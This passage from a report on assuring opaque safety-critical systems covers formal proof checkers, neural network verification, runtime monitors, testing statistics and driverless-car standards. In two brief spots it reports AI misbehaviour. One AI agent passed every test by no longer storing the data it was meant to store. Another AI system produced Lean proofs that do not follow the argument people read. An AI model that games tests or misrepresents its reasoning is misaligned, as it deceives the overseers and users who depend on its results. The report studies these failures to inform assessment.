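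Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers. Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs, so the developers added a version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

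A single bug in a proof checker could undermine every approval that relied on it. But this is one of the easier problems to manage, because people use the same checker for all kinds of proofs. Many of them have a reason to look for bugs in it, and anyone can run an old proof through a corrected version. A specification for one company's flight computer gets far less scrutiny.

### When the specification is wrong

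Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would notice this quickly, but longer statements are harder to check. The statement of the recently verified classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as the blog's author knows, nobody has checked carefully.

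Nobody can prove a false statement without exploiting a bug, but a statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof that looks like success. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data-compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also have this essential property while compressing nothing. Tests can be too weak in the same way. Lorica also describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

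The equivalent in aviation is the Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw, where the spoilers worked as specified but the requirement was unsafe. If Rushby is right that such requirements cause nearly all flight software failures, proof will mostly strengthen the step of checking code against its requirements, which already works well. Proof could still make the process cheaper and keep that step reliable when AI writes code that nobody on the project understands.

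An assessor should also be wary of a readable explanation that comes with a formal proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI system can translate a written argument into a Lean proof that does not follow it. Lean then checks only the formal proof, not the argument that people read. An applicant could therefore submit a clear explanation and a valid proof that give different reasons for the same conclusion.

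### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a neural network has to work directly from its arithmetic, since there is no programmer's reasoning to follow. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of units that pass on a signal, the whole network is a simple linear calculation. The difficulty is the number of possible sets, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for 300 units.

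*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Its advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers had trained 45 networks of 300 units each to reproduce in a few megabytes. To prove a property, the Reluplex program searched for a counterexample. It first ignored the rule that a unit must pass on either its total or zero, solved the much easier linear problem, and then repaired the units that broke the rule. It considered both possibilities for a unit only when repairs failed. If every branch ended in a contradiction, there was no counterexample. The researchers proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and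 speed. For another property the search found a counterexample, which is also useful to an assessor.

These networks were tiny by current standards. By 2025 α,β-CROWN, which had won the annual competition for verification tools every year since 2021, could handle image networks with millions of weights. It calculates upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs and splits the problem into cases only when those bounds are too loose. The competition has also used an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the properties checked for image networks usually concern one picture and slight changes to it, and a network's size is little indication of whether such a property matters for safety.

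ACAS Xu suited this approach because its inputs were a few numbers with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, and an engineer could say in those terms which advice would be dangerous. No one can write a formula that picks out all the pictures containing a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove a substitute, called local robustness. For a picture x and a small number ε, the property is

label(x′) = label(x) for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

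A robustness proof can show that faint changes to a particular picture will not alter a network's answer. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, or how the network will respond to a new pedestrian. The assessor therefore still needs other evidence that the network recognises people.

### A monitor and a simple backup

Engineers can often specify what a component must never do, even when nobody can specify everything it should do, and they can build something simple to enforce that limit. Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A sophisticated controller normally runs the system. A monitor compares the system's state with a safety limit, and a switch transfers control to a simple, well-understood controller before the system can cross the limit. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a secondary flight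 controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

ASTM International adapted the idea for drones in its 2017 standard F3269, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft systems more generally. Engineers now call this approach run-time assurance. The complex function can be opaque as long as the monitor, the switch and the backup meet the rigorous standards.

Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone that must not cross the boundary of an airport. The monitor reads the drone's speed and its distance from the boundary. The backup does nothing but brake to a hover. The monitor must hand over while there is still room to stop, which depends on five quantities:

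- The drone is flying towards the boundary at v = 20 metres per second.
- Detection and switching take t = 0.5 seconds.
- In that time the network might do the worst thing possible and accelerate at a = 4 metres per second squared.
- The backup can brake at b = 4 metres per second squared.
- The measured position may be wrong by e = 5 metres.

The monitor must therefore act when the distance falls to

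vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b + e = 10 + 0.5 + 60.5 + 5 = 76 metres.

At 10 metres per second the distance is only 28.5 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works or how often it is wrong. An assessor can check the formula by hand, and engineers can write a machine-checked proof that the code implements it.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

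The monitor also makes it easier to meet a demanding failure rate. Suppose the network would take the drone across the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it one time in a million. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the drone crosses the boundary

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

Testing can establish a rate of one in 1,000 hours, and the rest of the burden falls on components simple enough to analyse.

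### When the monitor fails

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about the physical world hold. If a strong tailwind cuts the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the drone could overshoot the boundary by about 20 metres, even though the monitor and backup met their specification. The engineers could allow for the wind with a larger margin, but the monitor would then interrupt normal flight more often, and operators may want to loosen it or switch it off.

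Sensors are a bigger weakness. If the satellite position is wrong by 40 metres instead of 5, the drone could cross the boundary by 35 metres. The network would probably be using the same position, so the error that sent the drone towards the boundary could also stop the monitor from detecting the danger. This is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate components fail together, and it invalidates the multiplication above. A monitor that relied on the faulty data unit in the Boeing 777 incident off Western Australia could have failed in the same way. A separate sensor of a different type helps, but it adds cost, and the system then needs a way to choose between the sensors when they disagree.

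The backup must also have something safe to do. A drone can hover and a reactor can shut down, but an airliner a few metres above the runway cannot just stop. Sometimes the backup could not be simple because it would have to do almost everything the complex controller does.

The approach works least well when the hard part is recognising the danger. A monitor can enforce a minimum distance from any object that radar detects. But to enforce a rule that applies only to pedestrians, it would have to recognise them, which would probably require another neural network.

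## How much failure-free testing can prove

Anyone who certifies an opaque design on its behaviour has to decide how much testing is enough. Even the best possible result, no failures at all, is limited in what it can show.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

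The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run. Engineers usually rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than one time in 20. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so after T failure-free hours they can say with 95 percent confidence that

λ < 3 ÷ T.

For equipment that acts only when called on, n demands handled correctly similarly give an upper limit of 3 ÷ n on the probability of failure per demand, at 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6 ÷ n.

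Aviation's ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets it, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Even the 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example fly only 100 million hours in 25 years. If the failure never happened in that time, engineers could conclude only that its rate was below three in 100 million hours, thirty times the ceiling.

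The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

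Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence to compare death rates before cars go on sale. In the December 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini agreed, provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence. He added that the calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A developer who updates the software every month therefore has to restart the count each time or show that the update could not have made the car less safe, which takes some understanding of the software.

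### Ways to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one unit would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that a programme can rarely afford to test more than ten.

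Another idea is to watch the failure rate fall as developers fix bugs and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years.

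*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such projections help so little. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one.

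Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the testing for their requirement takes 16 days. Few control systems are like this. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually have more work to do on each input. Emergency shutdown systems come closer, since they may act only once or twice a year. For such systems, Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests must present demands with the same probabilities as real operation. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow a better figure than one in 10,000 to be assumed for safety-critical software.

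Computers have since made it easier to run more tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores could complete the 4.6 million tests needed to show a failure rate of no more than one in a million, at 99 percent confidence, in under eight minutes. For a small program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, they could run all 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible inputs in less than four hours, which would make statistics unnecessary. With a single 32-bit number added to the inputs, running them all would take more than a million years.

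Rushby's limit is therefore practical, not mathematical. When a computer can supply the software's inputs, the difficulty is making them realistic and knowing the right answer to each. Ashmore's rig spent most of its time working out the right answers from a formal specification, and nobody has a formal specification for recognising a pedestrian.

### Even odds

The 3 ÷ T rule gives a limit on the failure rate. An assessor may prefer to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees T failure-free hours,

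P(another t hours without failure) = T ÷ (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next hour is 99.9 percent, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is 50 percent, and another 10,000 hours is 9 percent. An observer who wants even odds of another billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion.

Someone who starts with a favourable opinion of a system can draw a stronger conclusion from the same failure-free testing, but that conclusion then rests mostly on the opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs only if they have a scientific basis, which understanding the design can provide.

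### The chance that software is perfect

A steel part always has some chance of breaking, but a program may contain no dangerous mistakes, and then it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show how much this possibility matters by comparing three products. Each percentage is the chance that no copy fails during the product's whole life.

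| Product | Uses over its life | If it fails once in a billion uses | Once in 10 million | Once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 94% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 99.6% | 70% | about 0 |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | 5% | about 0 | about 0 |

A modest failure rate is enough for the reactor, but the cars make so many trips that even a rate of one failure in a billion trips makes at least one failure almost certain. If an assessor is justified in being 90 percent sure that the software has no dangerous defects, however, the chance of a failure is at most 10 percent over any number of trips. No feasible amount of testing could support that conclusion for the cars.

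"Perfect" here means that the software does what its users need, so a program like the spoiler logic at Warsaw, which correctly implemented a dangerous requirement, is not perfect. A high probability of perfection also doesn't indicate how bad the software is if it has a defect. Ariane 5's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket on its first flight, and one realistic test would have exposed it. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want testing even when the argument for perfection is strong.

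### A worked example with pessimistic beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation that combines a belief in perfection with test results requires the assessor's belief about every possible failure rate. Few people could defend such a complete set of beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the most pessimistic complete set that agrees with them.

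Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a shutdown system's software is perfect, and has no view on how bad it is otherwise. The system then handles 10,000 demands without failing.

1. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, the software fails with some unknown probability q on each demand.
2. The chance that it passes n tests is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If q is tiny, it does little harm. The worst value lies in between.
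3. Bayes's rule gives the chance that the next demand fails:

   0.1 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

4. For n = 10,000, this is largest when q is about one in 10,000. Then (1 − q)ⁿ is about 0.37, and the result is 0.0000037 ÷ 0.937, or about four in a million.

Before the tests, the worst case was that imperfect software always fails, so the bound was one in ten. The table shows how the result depends on the initial belief.

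| Belief that the software is perfect | Worst-case chance of failure before testing | After 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 110 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 28 in a million |
| 90% | 10% | 3.9 in a million |
| 99% | 1% | 0.37 in a million |

Someone who started out thinking every failure probability equally likely would put the chance of failure at about 100 in a million after the same tests. The 90 percent belief therefore lowers the estimate about 25-fold. This reduction is the reason for letting one leg of a two-legged safety argument reduce the testing in the other. The belief also cuts the number of failure-free demands needed to reach one in a billion from about a billion to 39 million. That is still too many for most test programmes, but a large fleet might accumulate that many in service.

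An assessor who assigns zero probability to the software being perfect, and states no other belief, gets no bound from this method. The most pessimistic belief is then that the software is bad and has passed its tests by luck, and no number of failure-free tests can rule that out.

A single failure also changes the calculation drastically, because it proves that the software was not perfect. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, after a few failures, the conservative method requires roughly ten times as many demands as a calculation using a common textbook starting belief. For some starting beliefs, no amount of later failure-free running is enough.

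### Where the 90 percent could come from

Bertolino and Strigini think a probability of perfection above 90 percent is plausible in two cases. The first is an extremely simple program, such as a few lines that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, that people have checked very thoroughly. The second is a claim that covers only particular dangerous failures, which a proof or similarly rigorous check excludes. In other cases, they say, even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify.

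Rushby has tried to estimate probabilities for the second situation. He thinks careful challenge could reduce the chance that a formal specification is wrong to about one in 10,000. He gives a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and one in 100,000 or less for a fault in the proof software. These are an expert's judgments, not measurements. The last figure is the chance that a fault lets a false result into a particular approval, so the flaw in Lean's kernel that people exploited in July 2026 doesn't refute it. But nobody has the records needed to confirm it.

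A developer's track record might supply the belief instead. If all n products made with a method have been perfect, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next product will also be perfect as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 90 percent after eight products. The new product must be similar to the old ones, though nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. The assessor must also know that all eight were perfect, but usually knows only that none has failed yet.

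None of this helps much with a large neural network. One that recognises pedestrians will have missed some during development, so the assessor already knows that it isn't perfect. A proof like those for ACAS Xu might justify the belief for a narrower claim, for example that a small network never advises a turn towards an approaching aircraft. Otherwise, the assessor could apply the belief to a simple monitor that limits what the network can do. Without a proof or a monitor, only the tests remain, and using them both to justify the 90 percent and to reduce the remaining doubt would count the same evidence twice.

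Defenders of behavioural evidence can reply that many opaque designs don't need to be perfect. London's examples are diagnostic systems, which compete with doctors who make mistakes far more often than one time in a billion. About 300 cases without an error are enough to show an error rate below one in 100, and a few thousand would allow for some mistakes. The number of tests needed is a strong argument against relying on tests alone for flight controls, but it hardly matters for systems that are allowed to make errors more often.

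### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers often want years of trouble-free service to count in place of tests. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, allows such claims. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and an annex to its seventh part shows how much failure-free history would support each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the figures, given here for 95 percent confidence.

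| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Failures allowed per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |

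These are again 3 ÷ T and 3 ÷ n, applied to the strict end of each range. The annex is non-binding guidance. A technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) sets out how existing software may be claimed as proven in use, but covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition of part 7, which rewords the annex and adds new examples, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new standard to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

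Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls work for the US nuclear regulator on a company's proposal to use existing software in new power reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, defend the statistics but think people who just "put in the numbers" usually misuse them. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. For that record to count, the system must receive exactly the same mix of inputs in the new job as in the old one, every past failure must have been noticed, and each run must be unaffected by earlier runs. They doubt anyone could show this for an operating system, which may never receive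 the same long sequence of inputs twice.

Two of their examples show that a small difference can matter. In some programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job. The service record will probably contain no such episodes. If the new installation occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail there, even though its inputs match the record in every other respect. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

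These conditions are easiest to meet for something like a reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after each demand. Confirming that it does requires looking inside the system, as engineers did with Thompson's tone circuit. So an argument that treats the product as a black box still depends on some evidence of how it works, though much less than a full explanation.

### Whether software failure is random

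Daniels and Tudor reject the statistics for most software because a program with a mistake in it, unlike a corroding bolt, fails every time the triggering conditions occur and never otherwise. Their example is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times, then fails when the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

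For the same reason, they say, a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Both give T = 1,000,000 in the formula, but the one-hour runs would never reach a fault that takes two hours to develop.

Ladkin and Littlewood agree that software fails systematically, but they say the randomness comes from its inputs, since nobody knows when the next fatal combination will arrive. If inputs arrive at random, a program that always mishandles one input in 10,000 has a steady one-in-10,000 chance of failing on each. Their conditions already exclude the counter program, because its behaviour depends on its history. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may work for a simple interlock with no memory. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often real software meets its conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood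 believe such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few adequate ones.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relaxes the condition that tests be independent. It lets an assessor state how confident they are of this, and calculates a pessimistic bound that allows for their doubt. But someone still has to suspect that failures might depend on a counter or the date before a calculation can allow for it. A tester who knew that the program handled dates could have set its clock to 29 February.

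DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from the numerical targets that the rest of the aircraft must meet. Ashmore adds a practical objection, that analysts who cannot estimate the software's failure probability sometimes enter an absurdly low one in the fault tree, such as 10⁻³¹. The software then seems to need no attention, and engineers spend their effort and weight allowance improving parts that matter less.

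Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal proof, supported by tests, and on the good safety record of software developed to DO-178B and DO-178C, which by then covered nearly 30 years. Relying on that record is also an inference from failure-free operation, but about a development process instead of a single product, and the next program may differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters. Daniels and Tudor also exclude both Boeing 737 MAX crashes from the record because, in their view, the software did what its requirements specified.

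## Automated driving and whether tests cover the conditions that matter

The calculations in the previous section apply only if the tests give a system the same mix of conditions that it will meet in use. Engineers can simulate that mix for a reactor protection system, but nobody can specify the full mix for a city street. A driverless car also interprets the street largely with neural networks whose workings no expert can follow. Driverless cars are therefore the most complete trial so far of whether tests can replace an understanding of the design.

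### Dangerous with nothing broken

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a coding mistake. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as its makers intended. Low sun may dazzle a camera, or a neural network may fail to recognise a person in an unusual coat. A companion standard from 2022, ISO 21448, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

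The standard traces such hazards to functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two kinds, incomplete requirements and technical limits on what the system can do. An insufficiency does no harm until something in the scene activates it, which the standard calls a triggering condition. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control radar with too narrow a field of view for curved roads. The cruise control works well until the car rounds a bend with a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane.

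An engineer who knows the angle of the radar beam can calculate which bends are too sharp for the radar, and so can list the triggering conditions before anyone drives. But when a neural network misses an object, the triggering condition may include bad weather or the object's odd appearance, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes a method for analysing these errors. No formula gives the set of appearances that a network will miss, so engineers have to search for them.

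### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. The examples here are invented.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The car stops for a pedestrian at a marked crossing in daylight | The car copes with a loose horse, which nobody had considered |
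| **Hazardous** | The car detects pedestrians late in fog | The car does not recognise a person carrying a mattress, and nobody has found out |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. The developers specify what the system should do and its operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which it is meant to work.
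2. They work out what hazardous behaviour is possible, such as braking too late or for no reason, and how much harm it could do.
3. They look for insufficiencies and for the conditions that would trigger them.
4. Where the risk is too high, they improve the design or narrow the domain, for example by suspending service in fog.
5. They test the known hazardous scenarios to check that the changes worked.
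6. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving long distances on public roads, and use statistics to estimate how much risk remains.
7. They decide whether to release the system, and keep watching it afterwards.

The sixth step is the hardest to judge. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, notes that the standard's criterion is whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", and that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no numbers. Counting the scenarios left in each group would not help, because one common scenario can matter more than a thousand rare ones. Calculation is also difficult because the standard's term "hazardous event" can be read in two ways, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).

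How well road testing finds the scenarios a car mishandles depends on how rare each kind is. Suppose a car meets such a scenario once every 1,000 hours on average. If ten equally common kinds cause all the trouble, each arises once in 10,000 hours, and engineers who drive for 30,000 hours can expect to find 95 percent of them. If there are 10,000 kinds, each arises once in 10 million hours. The same driving then uncovers about 30 of them, and fixing those leaves the car hardly safer than before. An assessor can tell the two cases apart from the developer's log, because new kinds stop appearing after about ten in the first case but keep appearing at the same rate in the second.

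Limiting a car to a stated domain reduces surprises but does not remove them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that, without a human driver, the system itself must normally keep the car inside its domain. For example, a car whose domain excludes fog has to recognise fog.

### From a sentence to a test

Developers cannot test "city driving" as a whole, so they break it into scenarios, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars". A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved, such as the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian appears. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, and only concrete scenarios can be run as tests. Because distance and speed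 vary continuously, a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to sample.

Developers run the samples in three settings. Simulation can cover huge numbers of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but a network that has learned from real camera images may react differently to computer-drawn ones. A test track uses the real car and its sensors, with a dummy instead of a person, for a much smaller number of cases. Public roads include conditions that the other two leave out, but dangerous cases there are rare and unpredictable. Developers therefore use track and road results to check whether they can trust the simulator, and then use the simulator to test large numbers of cases.

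To turn the results into a risk, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a method that uses three inputs: a limit λ on how often a functional scenario may cause harm of a given severity, the exposure e, which is how often the functional scenario arises, and the probability p(x) of each concrete version x when it does. The scenario passes if

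e × (sum of p(x) over every concrete version x that ends in harm) ≤ λ.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Take the pedestrian who steps out, with invented numbers. A car meets this scenario once in 1,000 hours, and the limit is one collision per 100,000 hours. The car needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and start braking, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance at speed v is

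0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 7).

The four right-hand columns show whether the car hits a pedestrian who appears at each distance, with the share of encounters at that distance in brackets.

| Car's speed | Share of encounters | Stopping distance | 10 m (2%) | 15 m (8%) | 20 m (20%) | 30 m (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 50% | 9 m | no | no | no | no |
| 40 km/h | 30% | 14 m | yes | no | no | no |
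| 50 km/h | 20% | 21 m | yes | yes | yes | no |

Four of the twelve concrete scenarios end in a collision, but they aren't equally common. If speed and distance are unrelated, the chance of a collision in an encounter is

0.30 × 0.02 + 0.20 × (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20) = 0.066.

At one encounter per 1,000 hours, this probability gives 6.6 collisions per 100,000 hours, well over the limit. The developers then cap the car's speed at 40 km/h when it passes parked vehicles. Half the encounters now happen at 40 km/h, so the chance of a collision falls to 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. The scenario just passes, with one collision per 100,000 hours.

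The table varies speed and distance because those are the conditions its author thought of. It is based on the assumption that the network recognises every pedestrian within the same half second. If one pedestrian in 20 is carrying something bulky, and the network takes a second longer to recognise these people, the stopping distance for them becomes 17 metres at 30 km/h and 25 metres at 40 km/h. The car then hits one in five of these pedestrians. The overall collision rate roughly doubles, to about two per 100,000 hours, but the entries in the table stay the same.

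A functional scenario that nobody has listed, such as a person lying in the road, adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Running a million more simulations of the listed scenarios would not reveal the omission. Someone has to think of the missing condition, or the car has to encounter it.

### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from the needs of the whole vehicle, treat the data sets as engineered products with their own requirements, and argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for its role. They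 must also plan how to monitor it in use.

Treating data as a product closes part of the gap in the pedestrian example. If the data requirements include people carrying bulky objects, an auditor can check whether the training and test sets contain them. But the requirements still come from a list that somebody wrote, which now covers attributes of pictures instead of features of traffic.

Requirements on a network's error rate need similar care. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of camera frames. If misses were independent, ten in a row would happen about once in 10 trillion sequences. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there in the tenth. The average miss rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often the car overlooks a person for a whole second, which is what matters for safety.

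### What regulators accept

UN Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021, was the first international rule for approving a form of automated driving. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, mainly on motorways, without needing the driver's attention. Such a system must not cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (text reproduced by Lexploria). *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* examines the models of a driver's reactions that the regulation supplies for three types of motorway event. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too. An assessor can apply this test without knowing how the system works, but only to those three types of event.

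City streets have too many types of event for that approach alone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks, therefore requires manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must outline the software architecture and explain how they selected scenarios for ordinary traffic, critical situations such as glare or heavy rain, and component failures. The regulation uses "operational safety" for SOTIF, the term used in ISO 21448.

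In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving in general, in the form of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two share their technical content but differ in legal force. The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law. At the start of December, the UN Regulation was still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

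Both texts centre approval on a safety case. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on performance after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

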